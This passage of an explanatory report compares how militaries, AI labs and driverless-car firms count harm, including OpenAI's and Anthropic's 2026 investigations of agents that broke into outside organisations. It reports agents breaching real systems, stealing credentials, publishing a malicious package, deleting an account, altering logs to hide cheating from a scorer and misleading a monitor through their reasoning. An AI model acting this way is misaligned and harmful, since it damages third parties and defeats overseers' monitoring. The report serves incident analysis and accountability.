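The commission had previously seen only an edited clip of two minutes and 17 seconds. The full footage showed that the explosion had also destroyed part of a neighbouring residential district. In an addendum to its report, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) concluded that the Dutch recordings must have made it clear to everyone involved that the strike had very probably killed civilians. It blamed a disorderly archive and an unwillingness to hand over evidence, and found that officials and service members had obstructed its search for the truth. Although parliament supported the commission unanimously, it had depended on the ministry to find the evidence.

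The exact death toll is still uncertain. The Iraqi organisation Al-Ghad documented 85 deaths, and Airwars believes there were probably more among displaced people whom local residents didn't know. The Dutch peace organisation PAX and its partners interviewed 119 affected civilians, according to its *Summary of humanitarian needs in Hawija* (2025). The commission had more trouble reaching witnesses. Airwars' *Official Sorgdrager Commission is reportedly not functioning as intended* describes how the defence ministry's safety concerns put the commission's planned visit in doubt, although Sorgdrager thought a close investigation required speaking to people there.

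The government still denies liability, although a vote in parliament led it to fund €4 million of projects in the region. The minister told the Tweede Kamer (2026) that he had travelled to Hawija in January 2026 to apologise in person. In a debate that June, an opposition member said the victims still had no redress of any kind.

### NATO's tracking cell in Afghanistan

Garrett's team and the Dutch commission were temporary, but NATO's force in Afghanistan set up a permanent cell to track civilian casualties, which CIVIC analysed in a 2014 study. Permanent staff can notice repeated mistakes that separate investigations tend to miss. McNerney and colleagues found that the American military usually treated each investigation as an independent event and learned little from earlier ones. They credit the American casualty cells with helping to ensure that somebody assessed every report.

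But a tracking cell can record only the information it receives. Troops who visited strike sites in Afghanistan in 2010 often found casualties that video analysts had missed.

United Nations figures also give little reason to think years of tracking had solved the problem. The UN's 2020 count for Afghanistan was much higher than the American one. But it covered all international forces and dates from long after the NATO cell began work, so it is a poor test of how accurate the cell's records were.

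### Which conditions made a difference?

The four main cases can be compared on five conditions that might make an investigation more accurate.

| | Kabul | Baghuz | Raqqa | Hawija |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside allegations | Press reports | Local reports, then the press | Long lists from NGOs | News reports, then NGO research |
| Contact with survivors | By journalists | None disclosed by Garrett | By Amnesty | By PAX and its partners |
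| Permanent staff | No | No | A small cell | No |
| Case-by-case publication | Admission, later a redacted file | Two-page summary without a toll | Short monthly entries | Full public report |
| Pressure from leaders or parliament | Yes | Yes, from Austin | Some, from Mattis | Yes, a unanimous vote |
| Official civilian deaths | 10 | None in the summary | 162 | At least 70 |
| Time from strike to that account | 19 days | 3 years | About 2 years | Over 9 years |

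Outside allegations are the only condition clearly present in all four cases. They are not enough on their own, since the coalition accepted only three of the 70 Airwars reports described earlier, but they can prompt a military to search its own records. According to Mother Jones, Africa Command first responded to Amnesty's March 2019 report on Somalia by insisting that none of its strikes had harmed civilians. But its commander ordered a review, and 16 days later he admitted the first two deaths near El Burr, blaming a "reporting error" for the earlier mistake.

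Pressure from above is nearly as common, and it was strongest in the Hawija case. It can force an organisation to investigate again, but Baghuz shows that it can't guarantee a better count. It also tends to follow press coverage and focus on a single strike. A defence secretary can't order a special review of every report in a backlog of hundreds.

The evidence that contact with survivors helps is better, because it doesn't depend only on these four cases. Among the reports the military accepted in Iraq and Syria, its death tolls held up best where journalists or NGOs had already worked on the ground. Military investigators have sometimes found witnesses themselves. After the March 2017 strike in west Mosul, they visited the site and used residents' testimony, and the coalition published a summary that May (Isler, 2017, *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty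 Incident*).

Outsiders can check individual published cases only if the entries contain enough detail. The Dutch ministry has since gone further than the coalition did, giving Airwars strike coordinates accurate to within 100 metres so that the two organisations could compare them with a list of allegations. Such coordinates make it much easier to work out whose bomb hit a house than an announcement that names only the nearest large town.

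The argument for permanent staff is the hardest to judge. Raqqa is the only one of the four cases in which a permanent cell did most of the investigating, and its count fell furthest short. But the cell had hundreds of reports to assess, while Garrett had 20 people for one incident, so a larger cell might have done much better.

Four cases can't show which of the five conditions matter most. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations are missing, and in Hawija several conditions were present at once. The cases are also famous because outsiders exposed them, so it is unsurprising that all four include outside allegations. A military that quietly found and corrected its own mistakes would attract less attention.

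The cases support the more limited conclusion that, for large or disputed strikes, investigators who only recheck the same military records are less likely to get the death toll right than those who also have evidence from people on the ground. There are exceptions, such as when Africa Command found its first two deaths in Somalia by searching its own files.

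## What happened when AI labs investigated their own incidents?

An AI company investigating one of its agents starts with better evidence than most military investigators get, because it already holds the transcripts and doesn't have to collect them from a battlefield. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, each investigated agents that had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies admitted responsibility within days of finding the evidence. But OpenAI had missed warnings for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's first report left out an incident and gave an explanation that the company later revised.

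### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether an AI model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain the models. An unreleased research model did most of the hacking, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

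| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another on a shared internal system, and reached the internet | A team noticed some of this around 26 May |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Responders investigated an alert and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared system until it failed | Responders found that agents had taken control of it, and shut it down |
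| 7 July | | Resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 17 July | | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | Investigated an alert and began stopping the test |
| 20 July | | Found evidence that its agents were responsible, and told Hugging Face |
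| 21 July | | Admitted responsibility publicly |

OpenAI's best chance to prevent the attack was probably in the first week of July. Its responders knew by 5 July that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. They blocked the weaknesses they had found, and the tests resumed two days later. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. But other staff knew about the board. One team had seen agents leaving messages in May, and the responders to the 27 June alert had connected that alert to the same behaviour. OpenAI therefore had much of the evidence it needed before the attack began, but nobody with the authority to keep the tests switched off had put that evidence together.

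OpenAI then discovered its own role partly by luck. The agents' activity on OpenAI's cloud systems set off the alert on 19 July. That activity was separate from the break-in at Hugging Face six days earlier, but staff investigating it found the stolen credentials that linked the two. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of the attack only when Hugging Face traced the OpenAI server name found in its own inquiry.

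OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening and learned about it a week later, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's first public statement made this easy to miss. Straight after describing the attack, it said that the company's security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which was true only of the activity on 19 July.

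OpenAI did act quickly once it had the evidence. Staff began shutting down the test about five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI told Hugging Face the next day and the public the day after that, while many companies would have spent longer consulting lawyers first.

### What OpenAI's report disclosed

OpenAI gave little detail for the first few days. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, and the next day Fortune noted that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack. The report came five weeks later. It was 37 pages long, with a timeline that went back to April and gave the time of many events to the minute.

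The number of victims is still hard to establish from the August report. Besides the four accounts on other services, OpenAI had mentioned in July "a few accounts" that agents had accessed during other tests. The August report describes activity on two outside services in detail but does not list the rest. It also reveals that agents had used login credentials belonging to real Hugging Face users on 13 and 26 May, during unrelated work. OpenAI has found no evidence that the activity on 26 May was connected to the July attack. One could fairly count the May episodes as separate incidents, but OpenAI gives no total.

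OpenAI also didn't explain exactly where it had looked for other incidents. It said in late July that it had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, and in August that it had reviewed "millions" of past runs for misbehaviour. Without knowing which runs those were, outsiders can't judge what the search might have missed.

The report is much stronger on severity. It states that agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its computing infrastructure. Hugging Face had already published its own post-mortem on 29 July, so OpenAI could not easily have understated the severity.

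OpenAI had more freedom in describing the damage to its own systems, and it disclosed a lot. On 19 July agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted another embarrassing detail, that on the same day a second internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, separately regained administrator access. OpenAI said none of this affected customer data. Outsiders would probably never have learned of these events if OpenAI had not disclosed them.

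OpenAI's explanation of the cause improved a great deal between July and August. At first the company said only that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test. By August its researchers had found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. The longer an agent had to work on a task, the more likely it was to join the discussion.

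The researchers also traced the behaviour to training, in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks. Some agents had earned rewards by cheating or tampering with the systems around them, which taught the model to do so more often. In one training run, more serious cases of agents sharing information through unauthorised channels became much more common. Only the developer could have discovered this, because nobody else has the training records.

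OpenAI still maintained that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to find solutions, while METR and Redwood Research concluded that they had mainly wanted to study the automated scorer. OpenAI's own report gives some support to METR and Redwood's conclusion, since its researchers found that models had tried to alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the scorer. With hundreds of agents involved, some may have been looking for answers while others were studying the scorer, but OpenAI did not discuss that possibility.

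### What OpenAI left out

Forlini found several gaps in the report. OpenAI did not publish any code or the prompt that had set the agents to work. Its staff had shown examples of the agents' messages earlier in August at Black Hat, a security conference, but the report quotes only one message, a short request for a missing file, and adds a made-up example. Hugging Face's post-mortem was shorter and more technical, with specific lines of code and evidence from its systems.

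The missing prompt may be the most important of these omissions. If OpenAI had told the agents to stay within the test environment, they disobeyed an instruction; if it hadn't, whoever wrote the prompt is partly at fault. Anthropic later tested something similar on one of its models and found that a reminder about which systems were off limits, given immediately before a harmful step, stopped the model 90 per cent of the time. OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about the prompt.

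OpenAI also said little about its staff's decisions, so the August report explains the agents' behaviour far better than it explains why nobody stopped them. OpenAI disclosed that responders let the test continue on 27 June, but not who decided this, what they knew about the earlier internet access, or whether anybody objected. The company said it was reviewing its response to such incidents separately, and accepted that "some early signals" could have led it to act sooner.

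Some of the more reassuring claims in OpenAI's report are hard to check. OpenAI said that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the attack happened even though staff had received alerts on 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI also said that in a new test, its normal product setup made agents over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure. The report attributes this result to the ChatGPT setup in one place and to the setup for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in another.

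### Anthropic's first search

Anthropic started looking for similar incidents two days after OpenAI's admission. Its cybersecurity tests are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. Staff began reviewing transcripts of these exercises on 23 July and stopped all such tests that day, when they saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By the following day they had found three incidents.

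Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that the company had reviewed 141,006 runs. In the three incidents, the prompt wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access. The error came from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the exercises.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's systems but stopped when it recognised the target was real.

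Anthropic tried to notify the three affected organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two at first, and neither had noticed the break-in. The earliest incident dated from April, so an organisation could have gone more than three months without knowing that an AI model had been inside its systems. Anthropic could have stayed silent with little risk of exposure, which makes its disclosure more impressive than OpenAI's admission about an attack that Hugging Face had already made public.

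### The fourth incident

Anthropic's first count of incidents was too low because staff had relied on an AI agent to find the transcripts of runs in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent missed a set of them. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR to examine. It searched the missing set and found a fourth incident, which it disclosed on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

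In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and then tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it from ending the run. It then broke into a third party's computer, collected passwords, changed settings and read one person's private information. Anthropic did not find out for about seven months.

The size of Anthropic's search, 141,006 records, does not show whether the search left out relevant ones. Anthropic missed one of the four incidents it now knows about, even though it did not misjudge any transcript it is known to have reviewed. That incident could have gone unnoticed for much longer if METR had not needed the files.

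The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity.

The scan found all four incidents Anthropic already knew about, which is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic has found the worst cases. But Anthropic knew what those four looked like when it designed the scan, so an unfamiliar kind of incident might have been harder to spot. The second stage also relied on Claude to judge other Claude models. In a separate experiment, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model's written reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning,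 the monitor flagged about half of them.

Anthropic reported only on incidents as severe as the four, so less serious ones remain uncounted. Even the number of severe incidents depends on what one counts.

| What to count | July report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3 | 4 |
| Runs in which Claude attacked outside systems | 6 | 7 |
| Organisations that Claude broke into | 3 | 4 |
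| Organisations that Claude broke into or that installed its malicious package | About 17 | About 18 |

The last row treats the 15 systems as belonging to 15 different organisations, which is how Anthropic described them in September. Anthropic believes they were all security companies that install new packages to inspect them, so most of them probably suffered little harm.

The transcripts also show that when Opus 4.7 broke into the company with the same name as its target, it found user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com". Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them. The accounts may have come from the other three runs that attacked the same company, although Anthropic doesn't say so.

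All four incidents took place in exercises built by Irregular. The total excludes a case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during the institute's own tests. Anthropic mentions that case and says it will study it separately. Excluding it is reasonable in a report on Anthropic's own testing, but it means the total doesn't cover every known time Claude has attacked real systems.

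### How severe were Anthropic's incidents?

In July Anthropic described the Opus 4.7 attack as the most serious in its impact, because the model had taken credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The September report added that the model had downloaded users' email addresses in bulk, read their data and deleted a user account. The July report did not mention the deletion, which is more serious than viewing an account.

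The later report was also less reassuring about the incident in which the research model stopped by itself. In July Anthropic had said this was consistent with newer models behaving better, but warned that three cases were too few to be sure. Its researchers then replayed the transcript many times from the point where the model recognised a real company. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the replays, and Anthropic now says the good outcome may have been luck.

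Anthropic also made mistakes that exaggerated the incidents. Its September report first said that the malicious package had stayed online for about 90 minutes and that the research model had got into several neighbouring systems. On 10 September, a day after publication, the company corrected these figures to less than an hour and one system. The July report had been more accurate on both points.

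### From operational failure to biased reasoning

Anthropic revised its explanation of the incidents more than its count of them. In July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers want. According to this explanation, Claude attacked real computers because it sincerely believed they were part of the exercise, and the main remedy was to seal the test environment properly.

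Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) still attributed the incidents to an operational failure, but added two alignment problems to the explanation. By September the company was calling these biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, meaning that it pursues a task even when this could cause harm. The open internet connection was still the immediate cause, and Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened without it.

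Anthropic explained the change by saying it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only basis was what Claude had written. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and in July investigators largely took this at face value. The company said it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had little time for analysis.

For the September report, researchers tested whether the model's written reasoning matched the evidence. They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of these results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly said so about only 1 per cent of its actions. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the real internet, but it rarely did so during the task.

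In another experiment, researchers replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays with or without the new evidence. If a sincere mistake had been driving its behaviour, correcting the mistake should have made more difference.

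Telling Mythos 5 bluntly that the system was on the public internet stopped every attempt to publish the package by the original route, although in 22 per cent of the replays the model looked for a simulated way to publish it. This complicates the case for recklessness, because the model was unwilling to attack a target once it had no room for doubt.

Opus 4.7's written reasoning, by contrast, acknowledged that the company was real but treated the attack as authorised. When researchers asked whether it had permission, 75 per cent of its answers were yes. When they asked who had given permission, every answer was that it had none. The July report had grouped these cases together more than the evidence justified, since a false belief that everything was simulated could not explain an attack on a company identified as real in the model's own reasoning.

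The July report already contained much of the evidence against the first explanation. In it, Anthropic quoted Mythos 5's remark that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", said that the model went to lengths that would have made a human participant suspicious, and reported that Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real system. Lack of time explains why the company had not yet run its experiments. It explains less well why the company confidently chose the more flattering interpretation, especially as Anthropic used that interpretation to distinguish its incidents from OpenAI's.

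On the other hand, Anthropic had warned in July that there was no perfectly sharp line between the two kinds of failure, and had promised to update its account. Within six weeks, it published experiments that undermined its own conclusion. A company mainly trying to protect its reputation could have left its first account unchanged.

The September report also blames one of Anthropic's own decisions. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which included exercises that reward a model for respecting boundaries and accepting failure. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now says it is "reasonably confident" that removing the exercises was a mistake. Few outsiders could have discovered this decision, and knowing about it is more useful to other developers trying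 to prevent similar incidents than a description of the faulty connection.

The new explanation is still provisional. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. They relied heavily on AI models to classify the results and could not check them all by hand. They also studied the fourth incident in much less depth than the others. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of these incidents, separates evidence that an agent did something from evidence about why. Anthropic's transcripts are excellent evidence of what the agents did, but its July report wrongly treated them as equally good evidence of why they did it.

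### Incidents that nobody was looking for

Anthropic published a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI incident, the one that worries it most. Outsiders can check this part of its work by reading what Mythos 5 wrote and deciding whether "biased reasoning" is a fair description. The company withheld the other transcripts in July to protect the organisations involved. OpenAI's report contained no transcripts, but the company gave about 1,300 to METR and Redwood Research.

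Records of Anthropic's four incidents were in its own files for months before anyone searched for them. The company admitted in August that its monitoring had largely overlooked the kind of tests in which they occurred, especially tests built by outside firms, and that it usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It searched thoroughly only because OpenAI had disclosed an attack, which OpenAI had connected to its own agents with Hugging Face's help. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, or had kept quiet about it, Anthropic might not have found any of the four incidents that summer.

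Lemieux and Abouzeid caution that the public record contains only what organisations have noticed and chosen to disclose, so it can't show how often agents do such things. A lab that has never searched its transcripts can truthfully say it knows of no incidents. Anthropic has urged other labs to carry out similar reviews.

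## How do companies count harm to the public from AI products?

OpenAI and Anthropic could find their agents' break-ins in their own transcripts, but a company's records may not cover all the harm its AI product does to a member of the public. A chatbot developer can store a whole conversation and never learn that the user went to hospital the next day. Company figures are easier to trust when outsiders can also see the harm and have decided what counts as harm. Driverless cars meet both conditions better than chatbots or image generators do.

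### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned largely by General Motors (GM). The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first press statement did not mention the dragging. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that the company later hired, staff did not yet know about it. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew. Some of them briefed the city's mayor's office, California's Department of Motor Vehicles and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. The employees tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but they never mentioned the dragging aloud. Poor internet connections probably spoiled the video in three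 of the meetings.

That afternoon Cruise sent NHTSA a mandatory crash report, which had to describe events before, during and after the crash but left out the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but did not correct the written account in a second report ten days after the crash, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

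Cruise counted the crash correctly and reported it promptly, but it got the severity wrong by leaving out that the car had dragged the woman. The omission also made the crash look like the fault of the human driver alone, when only Cruise's software could explain her injuries from the dragging. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car had misread the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop.

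Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. In January 2024 Cruise published the firm's conclusion that the evidence did not establish any intention to mislead regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" mentality and a fixation on correcting news stories that said the Cruise car had caused the crash.

Ten months later Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It paid a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend a charge while the accused meets certain conditions. Quinn Emanuel had concentrated on the spoken briefings, while the charge concerned the written report. This only partly explains why the firm's findings conflict with the admission, because the firm had also cleared employees more generally of trying to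 hide the details. The admission isn't perfect evidence either, since a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial.

Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel represented both Cruise and GM. The firm's report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but included nothing about GM's. Its search may therefore have left out people who influenced what Cruise disclosed. Still, the report was embarrassing enough to be useful, and prosecutors gave Cruise credit for publishing it.

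### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has published far more about its crashes than Cruise did. Up to June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 per cent. At the human rate, its cars would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over that distance instead of about 180. The company also reports a 95 per cent reduction in crashes that caused serious injury or death.

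Waymo's crash figures are unusually good because the company did not choose what to count. NHTSA's Standing General Order, in force since 2021, requires operators of driverless cars to report any crash that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The threshold is so low that about 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile an hour. Hiding an injury crash would also be risky, because the car's sensors record the impact and the other driver, the police or an insurer will often know about it.

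Human drivers report fewer of their crashes than Waymo does. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes and 60 per cent of crashes that only damage property go unreported to the police. Waymo's count is therefore probably more complete than the count it is compared with, the reverse of what happened with civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Without that correction, Waymo's injury rate would be about 74 per cent below the human rate.

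Outsiders can check the crashes one by one, because Waymo publishes the identification number of every federal report it used. The mileage is harder to check, and outside researchers commonly rely on the company's figures. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), for example, uses Waymo's published milestones and had to estimate from them how many miles fell within the cities and months it studied. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as a conflict between access and independence, because the operator often has the most complete data and also an interest in the result.

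But only a very large error in the mileage would change the conclusion. If Waymo had driven 10 per cent less than it claims, the reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82 to 80 per cent. Its injury-crash rate would match the human rate only if it had driven less than a fifth of the claimed distance.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, estimated that Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers (reported in Jang, 2026, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*). This doesn't conflict with the 82 per cent figure, which covers crashes with injuries.

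Robotaxi crashes injure people less often than human drivers' crashes partly because a robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. That part of the difference does not reflect driving skill. Jang compared 167 driverless crashes from several operators with human drivers' crashes of similar severity. Someone was injured in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes and 66 per cent of the human ones. But 87 of the driverless cars were empty, and among the occupied ones the share with an injury was 44 per cent. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap.

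Jang measured injuries per crash and Waymo measures them per mile, so the 42 per cent can't be taken off Waymo's advantage. Waymo also points out that its cars' airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. Its rate of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated is 82 per cent below the human rate, which suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of its advantage.

### What the crash reports leave out

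The law requires the reports, but company employees write them. Each combines fixed fields, such as whether an airbag inflated, with a written description. Jang found that at least 7.5 per cent of the descriptions of injury crashes did not mention the injury recorded in the fields. At least 18 per cent of those for airbag crashes left out the airbag, and at least 46 per cent left out police involvement.

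Some of these omissions are presumably harmless, since an employee may see no need to repeat information already given in a box above. But the descriptions can mislead a reader who relies on them. Jang had an AI model read them and decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes the fields indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model agreed in only seven. Cruise's report had a similar weakness, because the form had no box for dragging a pedestrian, so disclosing it depended on what an employee chose to write.

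Companies can also fill in the same box differently. When no human is in the car, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selected only the crashes marked "None" from 2021 to 2024 would get 455 Waymo incidents and one from all other companies combined. Including crashes with remote operators adds another 120. Neither company necessarily did anything wrong, but a careless comparison would leave out Cruise's crashes.

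Waymo's headline rate also deliberately excludes freeway driving, where Waymo says it has too few miles for a comparison, and crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police data on human drivers exclude those too. Both choices are reasonable, but as a result the rate can't reveal some of the problems behind Waymo's recalls. In one 2026 recall, NHTSA warned that Waymo's software might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy. In another recall that year, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the problem was that cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

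### The school buses

Waymo's count is much less reliable for dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. The car touched nobody, so mandatory crash reporting didn't cover the event.

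NHTSA learned from the news that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the investigation that October, lists one media report and no reports from the manufacturer. The investigators thought earlier incidents were very likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. By contrast, when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica the following January, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the mandatory report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026).

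NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's filing to the regulator, says the company's own monitoring picked up a car passing a bus on 22 September. In October, Waymo's engineers analysed "increased rates of events" of this kind and traced them to a software release from August. Waymo's cars are designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on. Waymo installed a fix in all its affected cars between 5 and 17 November, then decided in December to issue a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

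By then the Austin school district in Texas was keeping its own count, which was higher than Waymo's.

| Who counted | Period or date | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 | Traffic citations that Waymo linked to the August software |
| Austin school district | By 20 November 2025 | 19 | Documented illegal passes of its buses |
| Austin school district | By mid-January 2026 | 24 | The same |
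| Atlanta public schools | By November 2026 | 6 | Recorded violations |
| NHTSA | By 6 November 2026 | Confidential | Incidents found in its investigation |

Waymo knew about the district's figure when it filed its own, because a NHTSA official had cited the 19 incidents in an email to the company on 24 November (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Both figures could be correct, since a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation, and some passes may have had a different cause. Reconciling the figures should be easy, because the district has dates and video and Waymo has the cars' logs. But in the recall filing, Waymo gave only the number of citations, even though its engineers had been studying the rate of all such events.

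The Austin district's count isn't complete either. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the driverless car safety specialist Phil Koopman points out that the district's buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm, whereas reports from Atlanta depend on a witness seeing the car do it. Austin's larger total may therefore reflect better cameras rather than worse driving. Waymo's cars could have passed buses in other cities without anyone outside the company knowing.

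The outside count was most useful for testing whether the fix worked. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that five of the first 19 incidents happened after Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved old software, because Waymo was still updating its cars until 17 November. But in early December Waymo said it believed the fixes were sufficient and refused to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By mid-January the district had recorded five more violations, for a total of 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

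One of these later incidents had a cause that the recall did not address. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so human driving is a fairly low standard for comparison. Still, Waymo may have correctly fixed the fault it had identified but been wrong to think that this would solve the problem.

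In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post about the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). But if NHTSA's list includes Waymo's 12 citations, all from before the fix was complete, and most of the incidents came afterwards, there must have been at least 25. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That may well be true, but counting citations again leaves out any passes that nobody caught.

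### ChatGPT users in distress

Chatbots have no equivalent of a crash report that both the company and the victim would recognise. Wei and Heim note that the reporting rules for driverless cars do not generally apply to general-purpose AI, and that some developers have not given users a way to report harm. OpenAI has still published figures based on what people write to ChatGPT.

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15 per cent had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company claimed about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

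Counts made outside the companies are much smaller. In November 2025 The New York Times reported that it had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, and seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over suicides. The Human Line Project, a support group, collects accounts from users and their families.

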